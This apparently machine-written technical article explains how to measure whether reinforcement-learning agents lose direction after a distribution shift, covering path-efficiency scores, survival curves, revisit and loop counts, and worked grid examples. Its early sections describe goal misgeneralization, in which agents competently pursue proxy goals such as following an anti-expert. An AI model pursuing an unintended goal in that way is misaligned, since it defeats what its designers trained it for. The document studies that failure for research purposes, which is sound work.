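# Measuring loss of goal-directed behaviour in reinforcement-learning episodes

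## What it means for an episode to lose direction

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. In the basic loop described by Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020) in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent observes its state at every time step, performs an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. An agent that does well in training may still do badly when its environment changes, and low reward alone does not show why. The agent may be competently heading to the wrong place, or it may no longer be heading anywhere. Researchers have proposed various measures that help distinguish these cases, some based on the agent's path and others on the outputs of its neural network.

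An episode is one run of the agent, from its start to termination or a time limit. The sequence of states and actions in an episode is called a trajectory. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is usually a neural network. Many agents also have a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given state. This prediction is called a value estimate. In these agents the policy is called the actor, and training makes it more likely to choose actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. After training, only the actor is needed to choose actions. The critic can still produce value estimates, but they need not agree with what the actor does in an unfamiliar state.

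Test conditions that differ systematically from the training conditions are out of distribution, and the change from one to the other is a distribution shift. Examples include a new maze layout, an inverted camera image, and a longer time limit.

### Wrong goal or no goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show a single agent failing in both ways. The agent moves through a 3D world with obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for entering the correct next sphere and loses reward for entering a wrong one. In training, an expert bot that visits the spheres in the right order often accompanies the agent, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's visual input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead left the input unchanged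 and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the anti-expert and repeatedly lost reward, even though it could observe its past rewards.

The episodes with the anti-expert are a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, out of distribution, a goal other than the one the training reward was meant to instil. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls this other goal a proxy goal, and describes it as a reward function that calls for much the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. "Follow your partner" is a proxy goal in this sense. As long as the partner was an expert, following it meant visiting the spheres in order,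 so the two goals could not be distinguished in any training episode with the expert present.

The upside-down episodes are a capability failure, in which the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes the same distinction informally, between a policy that acts incompetently out of distribution and one that competently advances an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) also formalizes it in terms of whether a goal-seeking or a mechanical model better explains the trajectory. Shah and colleagues add that a case counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of reaching the intended goal in the test environment.

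Choosing a bad target is harder to distinguish from failing to reach one in agents that propose targets and then plan how to reach them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which deals with such agents, accepts the distinction as a sensible abstraction from behaviour, but points out that judging a target already takes capability, because the agent has to estimate whether and how it could get there. An agent with bad estimates of what it can reach will choose bad targets and also fail to reach them, so one fault in the network can produce both kinds of failure.

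Loss of direction is one form of capability failure, and a count of deaths and timeouts will mix it with the others. In one experiment with a platform game, Langosco and colleagues counted a run as a failure of capability if the agent "dies or gets stuck". An agent that runs straight for its goal, mistimes the last jump and falls into a pit has failed through a single slip, and every action before the slip makes sense as a step towards the goal. An agent that gets stuck jumping at a ledge slightly too high for it is also still pursuing a goal. An agent that shuffles back and forth on open ground is stuck too, but unlike the other two it may have lost direction, meaning that it is no longer trying to get anywhere.

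Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give evidence that a distribution shift does not usually make agents lose direction, at least in simple mazes. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour, with one object in each maze, and then tested them in mazes with two objects. For each pair of objects, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. They then gave each object a score, fitted to some of the pairs, and used the scores to predict which object the agent would favour in the rest. These predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, whereas the scores would have been useless if the agents had been choosing at random. However, the result only concerns which object an agent reached more often, so it is compatible with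 a fair number of episodes in which the agent reached neither, and any loss of direction would be found in those episodes.

### Why the difference matters

Capability failures and goal misgeneralization need different repairs. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a policy that plans with two learned models, one predicting which state will follow an action and the other predicting the reward in that state. Improving the state predictions should reduce capability failures. But if the reward predictions have a systematic bias, better state predictions can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Someone who mistook a wrong goal for incompetence could easily choose to improve the state predictions.

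More varied training helps with both problems, but only if the right features vary. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on procedurally generated levels, which taught them to navigate robustly. The agents did not learn the intended goal, because the object that gave the reward was always in the same place. Moving it in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a gridworld, a simple environment made of square cells, where an agent gathers apples and can pick up shields against monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the environment without monsters, and they behaved almost identically to agents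 trained on 200-step episodes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues try to find such situations automatically. In their method, an adversary chooses training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best attainable reward, so an agent with a proxy goal keeps encountering levels where pursuing the proxy loses reward. They prove that an ideal version of this training rules out goal misgeneralization within the given space of levels. Current algorithms only approximate the ideal, and some misgeneralization still occurs.

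Langosco and colleagues argue that competent pursuit of a wrong goal might be more dangerous than incompetence, because a competent agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one only risks accidents. The sphere-visiting agent is a small-scale example. It earned a large negative reward by following the anti-expert, and Shah and colleagues note that doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The argument addresses how bad each failure can get but not how often it happens, and it is weaker where standing still is itself dangerous.

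In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same task many times and split the error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of variance in their errors. They conclude that future systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is a reason to take incoherent failure seriously, but variance does not always indicate the absence of a goal. For example, an agent that gets stuck in the same corner on every run has no more direction than one that wanders, but its errors are all bias and no variance.

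### A definition, and what it depends on

An episode has lost direction when no goal in a stated set predicts the agent's actions better than chance, although at least one did earlier.

An agent can lose direction only if its behaviour was goal-directed before, since a network with random weights also moves aimlessly but has lost nothing. "Before" can mean during the training episodes, or earlier in the same episode if the agent started well and then faltered. In the usual test, the network's weights stay fixed after training, so the policy is the same function and only the states are new. The loss is therefore in the agent's behaviour, and the network may still have the ability to navigate even if the new inputs don't elicit it.

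In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how much better than chance a goal predicts a policy's actions. They point out that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if they act differently in the start state and so spend their time in different parts of the environment. A fall in the score after a distribution shift may therefore partly reflect where the agent ended up.

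The stated set of goals matters even more. If the set is rich enough, no episode can count as having lost direction, because for any deterministic policy there is a goal that rewards exactly the actions the policy takes. An agent can also look aimless because the set omits the goal it is pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge both problems and advise reading a low score as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not as evidence of its absence.

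In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how one could distinguish an agent that wants to win a tennis match from one that wants to win it by a certain margin, and whether a mouse heading for a piece of cheese wants that piece or any cheese. Since every added detail makes a new goal, they conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective, measurable property. A score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system.

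The objection seems right about absolute scores, but it is weaker against a before-and-after comparison. If researchers fix the set of goals before they look at the test episodes, and use the same set for both conditions, others can check whether fit dropped, whatever they think goals are. The researchers would still have to say which set they used.

### Four episodes on a small grid

The measures are easiest to compare on an example small enough to work by hand. The example is an open 5 by 5 grid, with columns and rows numbered from 0 to 4. The agent starts at (0,0), the bottom left corner, and moves one cell right (R), left (L), up (U) or down (D) at each step. In training the goal is always at (4,4), the top right corner, and the agent reliably takes a shortest path to it. In the test the goal is at (4,0), the bottom right corner. An episode ends when the agent enters the goal cell or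 after 8 steps, which is just enough to reach the old goal.

The agent sees the whole grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same kind of set-up, partly because full visibility removes the need to guess at hidden states. There are no walls or hazards inside the grid, so the agent cannot make a fatal mistake.

| Episode | Moves | Cells visited, in order | Ends at |
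| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | R R R R | (0,0) (1,0) (2,0) (3,0) (4,0) | test goal |
| B | U U U U R R R R | (0,0) (0,1) (0,2) (0,3) (0,4) (1,4) (2,4) (3,4) (4,4) | training goal |
| C | R L U D R U D L | (0,0) (1,0) (0,0) (0,1) (0,0) (1,0) (1,1) (1,0) (0,0) | start |
| D | R L R L R L R L | (0,0) (1,0) (0,0) (1,0) (0,0) (1,0) (0,0) (1,0) (0,0) | start |

In episode A the agent appears to go straight to the new goal. However, an agent that still had the old goal, (4,4), could succeed here by luck, because a path to (4,4) can also begin with four moves to the right, and the episode stops before the agent can turn upwards.

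Episode B looks like goal misgeneralization. The agent takes a shortest path to where the goal used to be and arrives on the last permitted step. In episode C it seems to wander, trying all four directions and never getting further than the cell diagonally next to the start. In episode D it oscillates between the start and the cell to its right until time runs out. B, C and D all miss the test goal, so a reward for reaching it is the same in all three.

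A first way to compare these episodes is to count the moves towards and away from each possible goal. Every move in these episodes changes the number of steps to any given cell by exactly one. C and D both finish where they started, so for each of the 25 cells, four moves lead towards it and four lead away, and no cell stands out as the agent's goal. In B, all eight moves approach (4,4). But if an observer considered only the intended goal, (4,0), B would have the same even split as C and D, because its four upward moves lead away from (4,0) and its four moves to the right lead back towards it. That observer could not use this count to distinguish B from the aimless episodes.

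A longer list of goals can have the opposite effect. In C the agent leaves the start cell three times, first to the right, then upwards, then to the right again, so no fixed rule that assigns one action to each cell could have produced the episode. Such a rule could have produced D, where the agent always moves right from (0,0) and left from (1,0). If the list includes "alternate between these two cells" as well as the 25 places to reach, D counts as flawless pursuit of that goal.

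## Path efficiency and time to goal

Tests of navigation agents usually ask whether the agent reached its goal and how direct its path was. Success weighted by path length, or SPL, combines the two in one number. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed it on behalf of a working group that wanted navigation researchers to use compatible tests. Each test episode gets the score

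$$\text{score} = \text{success} \times \frac{\text{shortest}}{\max(\text{shortest},\ \text{taken})}$$

where "success" is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, "shortest" is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and "taken" is the length of the path the agent took. SPL is the average of these scores over all the test episodes. A successful episode scores 1 if the agent took a shortest path and 0.5 if its path was twice as long. A failed episode scores 0 whatever the agent did.

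In the small grid, episode A scores 4/4 = 1, while B, C and D all score 0. SPL therefore does not distinguish the agent that walked straight to the old goal from the agents that stayed near the start.

Averaging SPL over many episodes also hides whether an agent often fails or takes long paths. As Anderson and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds in half its episodes by optimal paths has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but takes paths twice as long as necessary. The first agent may wander aimlessly in the episodes it fails. Dividing SPL by the success rate distinguishes the two agents, because it gives the average path efficiency of the successful episodes alone, which is 1 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second.

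The two parts can also move in opposite directions. *I2O2I-Nav* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on finding a named object inside a building. The OmniNav agent succeeded in 38% of episodes, with an SPL of 35.73%. A larger system that used OmniNav for movement, but checked the results and replanned when a step failed, succeeded in 40.5% of episodes with a lower SPL of 32.26%. It travelled 46 metres on average, compared with 21 for OmniNav alone. Retrying after a mistake lengthens the path, but it is little evidence that the agent has stopped pursuing its goal.

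### Passing the goal and stopping at it

Anderson and colleagues recommend requiring the agent to signal that it has finished, and counting an episode as a success only if the agent is close to the goal when it does so. Otherwise an agent could succeed by stumbling on the goal. The small grid does not follow this rule, so an agent still heading for (4,4) could produce episode A. If that agent had to choose when to stop, it would pass through (4,0), turn upwards and fail.

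Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, define an oracle success as an episode in which the agent comes within the success distance of the goal at any step, whether or not it stops there. They interpret a large gap between oracle success and ordinary success as difficulty in learning when to stop. But an agent that passes the goal on its way to somewhere else produces the same gap, so the gap alone is not evidence of a stopping problem.

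Even when an agent stops properly at the goal, there is some doubt about what it was doing. *Stay on the Path* (2019) gives the example of an agent that gets a perfect SPL by reaching the end point, even though it ignores the route in its instructions.

### Counting actions, time and distance

Many agents turn on the spot as a separate action, which adds nothing to their path length. *Learning to Set Waypoints for Audio-Visual Navigation* (2020) therefore uses success weighted by number of actions (SNA), which replaces the two path lengths in SPL with the fewest actions needed to reach the goal and the number the agent took. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain the difference with two agents that follow almost the same path, one of which turns needlessly left and right before each step forward. Their SPL is similar, but the agent that keeps turning has a lower SNA.

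*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (Yokoyama, Ha and Batra, 2021) uses times instead of lengths or counts. Its score for a successful episode is T/max(C, T), where C is the time the agent took and T is the shortest time in which a robot with its speed and turning limits could have reached the goal. The fastest path is not always the shortest. A robot that can steer while moving may get round a corner sooner on a wide curve than by stopping, pivoting and setting off again. SPL would give the slower, shorter path a higher score, and it also ignores pauses.

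On the small grid every action takes one step and moves the agent one cell, so both variants equal SPL. They also share SPL's main defect here. Every failure scores 0, so an agent that spins on the spot until time runs out gets the same score as one that walks to the old goal.

Final distance to the goal distinguishes between failures. Anderson and colleagues suggest it as an additional measure and advise measuring it along the shortest open path, because an agent separated from the goal by a wall may still have a long way to go. But Huang and colleagues measure it in a straight line, and Wang and colleagues define it that way too. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) describes runs that never reach the goal by reporting how much the agent reduced its distance to the goal and how long its path was. SoftSPL, one of the measures in *Teledrive* (2024), accounts for partial progress by replacing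 the 1 or 0 for success in SPL with the fraction of the starting distance that the agent closed.

These additions do not help with B, C and D. All three end 4 moves from the test goal, as far away as they started, so their distance reduction and SoftSPL are 0. The closest distance reached during the episode is misleading. In C and D the agent steps onto (1,0), 3 moves from the goal, but in B it never gets closer than 4, so treating closeness to the goal as a sign of goal-directed behaviour would rank B last.

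Ranking by distance to the old goal, (4,4), would put B first, since B ends there while C and D end 8 moves away. But the observer would have to think of that goal beforehand.

### Net displacement

The straightness index, a ratio used in studies of animal movement, separates B from C and D without requiring a specified goal. It is the distance between the agent's first and last positions divided by the length of its path. The index is 1 if the agent took a shortest path to wherever it ended up, and 0 if it finished where it began.

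| Measure | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPL | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path length | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Final distance to test goal | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Closest distance to test goal | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Net displacement ratio | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps to test goal | 4 | more than 8 | more than 8 | more than 8 |

Distances in the table are counted in moves. Using straight-line distance would give B a ratio of 5.66/8 = 0.71, which would penalise it for not moving diagonally even though the grid does not allow diagonal moves.

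The ratio fails on some purposeful journeys. An agent that patrols the edge of a 3 by 3 block of cells (R R U U L L D D) ends where it started, so its ratio is 0. An agent that walks four cells to the right to collect something and brings it home (R R R R L L L L) also scores 0. The ratio therefore doesn't distinguish either journey from C and D.

Walls can also lower the ratio when the agent takes the shortest available route. If a wall fills the cells (1,0), (1,1) and (1,2), the shortest route from (0,0) to (2,0) is U U U R R D D D. The agent makes 8 moves and ends 2 cells from its start, so the ratio is 2/8 = 0.25. Measuring displacement along the shortest open path, as Anderson and colleagues recommend for distance to the goal, corrects this to 8/8 = 1. The observer then needs a map of the walls, but still does not need to know the goal.

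Splitting the episodes into shorter windows helps with the patrol and the return trip. In windows of four moves, both halves of each journey score 1, while both halves of C and D score 0. The scores depend on the window length, though. In windows of one move, every episode scores 1, and in windows of four, an agent that patrols a 2 by 2 block scores 0 because it returns to its start every four moves.

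When the required stops are known, the observer can use them instead. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a set of tasks in the block-building game Minecraft, compares the agent's path with the shortest route through all the stops in order. *Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation* (2025) lists progress weighted by path length, a measure that gives partial credit on journeys with several goals.

The ratio also depends on episode length. After n random moves on a large open grid, an agent is typically about √n cells from its start, so the ratio is about 1/√n, or 0.35 after 8 moves and 0.1 after 100. A fall from 0.35 to 0.1 may mean only that the later episodes were longer, so comparisons should use episodes or windows of equal length.

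A high ratio does not prove that the agent is pursuing a goal. A faulty network that outputs "right" in every state produces a straight path until the agent hits a wall. An agent that moves two cells and then stands still for the remaining six steps also has a ratio of 2/2 = 1. Dividing by the number of steps instead would give 2/8.

Some agents in current tests hardly move. When Shu and colleagues tested agents on finding a way out of a building, Uni-NaVid travelled 1.14 metres on average and failed in every episode, while OmniNav travelled 156 metres on average and succeeded in 29% of episodes. Huang and colleagues warn that the short paths of some failed agents reflect a lack of progress and should not count as efficiency. A report of the ratio should therefore include the path length.

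The measured path length can also depend on how often the researchers record the agent's position. In *Mine Odyssey*, they recorded it about once a second and could miss movements in between. If only every second position were recorded in the small grid, C's path would appear to take 4 moves instead of 8. In D, the agent would seem never to have left the start, and the ratio would be 0/0. Infrequent recording can therefore miss rapid back-and-forth movement, which would also distort a count of revisits or reversals.

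### Runs that never arrive

Time to goal is the number of steps the agent takes to reach the goal. It is 4 in episode A. In B, C and D, the agent had not reached the goal when the episode ended, so we know only that the time is more than 8 steps. Statisticians call such an observation censored.

Some researchers have avoided the problem by changing the measure. According to *Deep Learning for Embodied Visual Navigation Research* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), early work reported the average number of steps to the target, but later work turned to success rates as tasks became harder and many runs failed. A success rate includes failed runs but doesn't show how long the successful ones took.

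Averaging time to goal over successful runs alone can make a deterioration look like an improvement, because it leaves out the failures. Suppose an agent makes ten runs before a distribution shift, with a limit of 20 steps per run. Four runs take 6 steps, four take 10 and two take 14, for an average of 9.2. After the shift, the four easiest runs still take 6 steps, but the other six run out of time. The average over successful runs has fallen to 6, although the agent now fails more often than it succeeds.

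The results of Shu and colleagues probably include a case of such selection. In the object-finding task, Uni-NaVid succeeded in 7% of episodes with an SPL of 7%, so its successful paths were perfectly efficient. But it travelled only 0.59 metres on average, which suggests it succeeded only when the object was close.

Yokoyama and colleagues rejected average completion time because it depends on the size of the environments and does not show how well the agent could have done.

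A survival curve avoids these errors. It plots, for each number of steps, the proportion of runs that have not yet reached the goal. In the example, the curve before the shift drops from 1 to 0.6 at step 6, to 0.2 at step 10 and to 0 at step 14. After the shift, it drops to 0.6 at step 6 and stays there until the 20-step limit. The median time, where the curve crosses 0.5, rose from 10 steps to more than 20. The area under the curve up to the limit is the average number of steps a run takes before it reaches the goal or the limit, which rose from 9.2 to 14.4. This average uses every run and doesn't depend on assumptions about what would have happened after step 20.

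If runs have different limits, the usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Each time runs reach the goal, it multiplies the curve by the proportion of runs still under observation that did not arrive. Suppose that four of ten runs arrive at step 6, two reach their limits at step 8, and two of the remaining four arrive at step 10. The curve is 0.6 after step 6 and 0.6 × 2/4 = 0.3 after step 10. Counting the two runs that reached their limits as not having arrived would give 0.4, and leaving them out would give 0.25.

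The method assumes that interrupted runs would have gone on to do as well as the others, which is doubtful when the time limit depends on the task. *Answering Without Arriving* limits each run to three times the length of its reference path, so runs with nearer goals have shorter limits. Dividing each run's time by its reference length solves this, because every run then has the same limit of 3.

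An agent that dies, or stops for good in the wrong place, should stay in the group that never reached the goal. It should not count as interrupted, because more time would not have helped it.

A longer limit can also make an aimless agent look better than a purposeful one. An agent that moves at random on the small grid will eventually reach (4,0), so its survival curve keeps falling. The curve stays flat for an agent with the wrong goal that walks to (4,4) and waits there, as it would for D if D went on in the same way.

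### Longer routes and hidden goals

A distribution shift can change all these scores even when the agent is as goal-directed as before. If the test grid has a wall across the cells (2,0) to (2,3), the only way from (0,0) to the test goal at (4,0) is over the top, and the shortest route takes 12 moves: four up, four right and four down. An agent that follows this route perfectly runs out of time after 8 steps, at (4,4). Its trajectory and its SPL of 0 are the same as in episode B.

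Distance along the open path distinguishes the two cases because it takes the wall into account. The agent started 12 moves from the test goal and ended 4 moves away, so each of its 8 moves brought it closer. With a limit of 12 steps, it would reach the goal with an SPL of 1, but its time to goal would be three times that of episode A.

Time to goal also depends on how researchers define an action. In *Semantic Audio-Visual Navigation in Continuous Environments*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an agent move in steps of 0.25 metres and turn in steps of 15 degrees, whereas an earlier version of the task confined it to points a metre apart. The reference solutions needed 78.49 actions on average, compared with 26.52 in the earlier version.

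Hiding the goal lowers SPL even when the agent searches as well as possible, because SPL compares the agent's path with the shortest path, which an agent can reliably take only if it knows where the goal is. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be at (4,0) or (0,4), and the agent can see it only on entering the cell. Each corner is 4 moves from the start, and the two are 8 moves apart. The agent scores 1 if it tries the correct corner first and 4/12 otherwise, so its best possible average is 2/3, if it has time to visit both corners. Anderson and colleagues expected an SPL of 0.5 to be good in complex, unfamiliar environments, and suggested testing people in the same environments to calibrate the score.

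In Zeng and colleagues' task, the goal is an object that makes a sound for part of the episode. The sound begins up to 5 seconds after the start, and until then the agent has to explore without any information about the goal. The sound lasts 15 seconds on average, or about 60 simulation steps, so the agent may have to finish the route from memory. Movement that looks aimless is expected at the beginning of the episode. If the agent strays after the sound stops, it may have forgotten where the goal was.

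Huang and colleagues tested how well an agent could find a continuously sounding goal when noise masked it. The agent, trained partly by reinforcement learning, searched industrial buildings using only sound and a depth sensor. Between the lowest and highest of four fixed noise levels, its success rate fell from 67.1% to 31.2% and its SPL from 59.3% to 23.7%. The average efficiency of its successful paths fell only from 0.88 to 0.76, so most of the drop in SPL came from failed episodes. The average final distance to the goal rose from 7.89 to 18.39 metres.

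None of these figures shows whether the agent was wandering when it failed, and it may well have been heading steadily in the wrong direction. Huang and colleagues checked how well the agent's audio system estimated the direction of the sound. In the quieter of these conditions, the median error was 11.47 degrees, but the mean was 32.02 degrees because a minority of the estimates were badly wrong. An agent that follows a bad estimate in a straight line would have a low SPL, a large final distance and a net displacement ratio close to 1.

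## State revisits, loops and dithering

The net displacement ratio is 0 for both episodes C and D, although the agent wanders among four cells in C and only moves back and forth between two in D. Counting returns to earlier positions distinguishes them, and the observer doesn't need to know the agent's goal or have a map.

The revisit share is the fraction of visits that are to states the agent has already visited, counting the start as the first visit. Episode C has nine visits to four different cells, so five visits are repeats and the share is 5/9. Episode D has nine visits to two cells, so the share is 7/9. In A and B the agent never returns to a cell, so the share is 0.

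The reversal rate is the share of moves after the first that undo the previous move. In C, the agent undoes one move to the right and two moves upwards, so the rate is 3/7. In D, every move after the first is a reversal, so the rate is 1.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a cycle as a sequence of steps that starts and ends at the same state. A cycle's length can be measured each time the agent returns to a state by counting the steps since it was last there.

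| Measure | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revisit share | 0 | 0 | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| Reversal rate | 0 | 0 | 3/7 | 7/7 |
| Cycle length at each return | none | none | 2, 2, 4, 2, 4 | 2 every time |

Taufeeque and colleagues merge overlapping cycles before counting them. This is a sensible way to count bouts of looping, but it would turn C and D each into a single eight-step cycle.

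The reversal rate detects only cycles of length 2. An agent that circles a 2 by 2 block twice (R U L D R U L D) has a revisit share of 5/9, the same as C, but a reversal rate of 0.

C and D are different kinds of failure, since the agent's reversals look like noise in C and like a fixed rule in D. An agent that picks at random among the moves that keep it on the grid reverses with probability 1/4 in the interior, 1/3 at an edge and 1/2 in a corner. Over the cells in C, these probabilities add up to 2.6 expected reversals, and the agent made 3. Over those in D they add up to 2.8, but the agent made 7, which a random agent would do once in 648 attempts.

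Like the net displacement ratio, the revisit share depends on episode length. In 100 moves on a grid of 25 cells, at least 76 of the 101 visits must be repeats.

### What counts as the same state

The trip to fetch an object and bring it home (R R R R L L L L) has a revisit share of 4/9 if the state is just the agent's position. If the state also records whether the agent is carrying the object, every state on the way back is new and the share is 0. In Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets, walking back over the same squares after pushing a box is likewise not a cycle, because the box has moved.

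In a continuous environment an agent almost never returns to exactly the same coordinates, so the observer has to divide the space into cells. The result can depend heavily on their size. Suppose an observer groups the small grid's columns into 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and 4 alone, and groups the rows the same way. The observer can then count every recorded position as a visit, or only each entry into a different cell.

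| Revisit share | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original cells | 0 | 0 | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| Larger cells, every position counted | 2/5 | 4/9 | 8/9 | 8/9 |
| Larger cells, only entries counted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When cells are large and every position is counted, the direct paths in A and B seem to contain many returns, and C and D have the same score. If only entries are counted, the measure misses the looping in C and D, because the agent never leaves its first cell. Very small cells can also hide loops, because an agent that drifts by a few millimetres on each lap keeps entering new cells. An agent that trembles across the border between two cells will seem to make many returns. Observers can reduce these risks by choosing the cell size on training episodes, where a competent agent should rarely return, and by reporting the share for several sizes.

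*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) used a measure of novelty that could also detect returns to earlier states in environments that the agent sees as images. Each 64 by 64 frame was shrunk to 21 by 21 by averaging small blocks of pixels, then compared with similar earlier frames in the same episode. A small distance between frames suggests that the agent has been in much the same situation before. The paper used this distance as a training reward for exploration, not to diagnose failures. If used to detect loops, it would treat two corridors that look alike as one place, and moving enemies or scenery could make every frame look new.

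### Two meanings of dithering

In research on exploration, dithering means adding random noise to individual actions. A common form is ε-greedy, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action it currently estimates to be best. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) also classes Boltzmann exploration as dithering. This method chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values.

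*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) argues that dithering strategies do not explore in a sustained way and can therefore need exponentially more data. If a reward lies ten correct moves away and each random move is correct half the time, only one attempt in 1,024 will reach it. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* adds that a dithering agent never rules out bad actions and tends to avoid a step with an immediate penalty, even if it leads towards a treasure chest. Deep exploration, the proposed alternative, takes into account what an action will allow the agent to learn later.

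An agent can dither in this sense and still have a clear direction. For example, an agent that heads right across open ground, but takes one of the four moves at random 10% of the time, reverses on only about 5% of its moves.

Dithering can also mean switching between targets without committing to any. To measure this, an observer lists the possible targets and notes which one each move favours. A move favours a target if it brings the agent closer to that target but not to the others. The switch rate is the share of such moves, after the first, that favour a different target from the previous one. If the targets are the corners (4,0) and (0,4), moves right or down favour the first and moves left or up favour the second. The switch rate is 0 in A, 1/7 in B, 5/7 in C and 7/7 in D.

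The switch rate depends on which goals are listed, as does any measure that needs a list of goals. If the targets are the test goal at (4,0) and the old goal at (4,4), horizontal moves favour neither. Only the four vertical moves in C count, and they alternate, so its switch rate is 3/3. D has no vertical moves, so it has no switch rate, even though it is the most obvious oscillation of the four.

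The number of moves between switches also helps distinguish a single random step from a real change of course, since both can produce the same number of switches. Taufeeque and colleagues built a Sokoban level with two equally good paths to a box. Their agent took three steps along the right-hand path, returned to the start and went left. In another level, the agent pushed a box onto a target, removed it, pushed a second box onto the same target, and continued swapping the two indefinitely. Each run of moves makes sense as an attempt to place one of the boxes, but the agent never makes lasting progress. They report that such cases are rare.

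### Why a trained policy can loop

Suppose a policy has no memory and always takes its most probable action in a deterministic environment. If the agent returns to an earlier state, it receives the same observation, takes the same action and reaches the same next state as before. It therefore repeats the same cycle until time runs out. On the small grid, such an agent must revisit a cell by its 25th move unless it reaches the goal.

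The loop in D needs only one fixed action in each of its two cells. Neither action has to be a gross error, since the network may have scored two actions almost equally in each cell. In training, the agent learned actions that formed a path. When the goal moves, the actions in neighbouring cells may no longer fit together.

A little randomness is enough to break such a loop. If the agent takes the looping action with probability 0.9 at each step, it completes the eight moves of D 43% of the time, but stays in the loop for 50 moves only 0.5% of the time. The rate of escape depends on the policy entropy, which measures how spread out the action probabilities are. Sampling actions in training but taking the most probable action in testing may therefore create loops that are not caused by the new environment.

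*Rogue-Gym* (2019) describes an agent that got stuck without being fully deterministic. After training on only 10 levels of a dungeon game, the agent moved left from the start of an unfamiliar level with a probability of 85% and later got stuck in a passage. Its score averaged 0.6 over ten trials, while an agent trained on 40 levels scored 503.9. The second agent's training also penalised large network weights, so the number of levels may not explain the whole difference.

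An agent that usually has a clear direction can also get stuck. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually pursued the gem but occasionally got stuck in a corner.

### Randomness and memory as remedies

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that standard training tends to produce policies that cannot recover from a wrong guess. In their simplest experiment, an agent had to choose which of ten labels matched the type of clothing in an image. It kept guessing at the same image until it was right or had used up 20 steps, and it lost 1 point for each wrong guess. They trained it on 10,000 images with a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action and takes the best one.

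On new images, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label at every step, losing 20 points. One alternative version guessed at random after a first mistake, and another tried the labels from most to least likely without repeating any. All three did equally well on the training images, but both alternatives did better on new ones. After a wrong first guess, the random version loses about 9 points on average within the step limit, and the version that never repeats a label loses at most 9.

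This happens because limited training leaves the agent uncertain about the new environment. The image shows everything needed to identify the clothing, but the agent has not seen enough examples to be certain how images map to labels. It is as if each test episode took place in one of several possible environments and the agent did not know which. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge and a POMDP is a decision problem with hidden information. They prove that the best policy generally needs memory, because a failed action is evidence about which environment the agent is in. The best policy without memory generally acts partly at random.

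For the guessing task, they derive the best memoryless policy, which chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the label is correct. If two labels have chances of 0.8 and 0.2, the policy chooses them with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the expected number of wrong guesses is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. Always choosing the likelier label would fail on every guess in a fifth of episodes, for an average of 4 wrong guesses with a 20-step limit. An agent with memory would try the other label after a mistake and average 0.2 wrong guesses.

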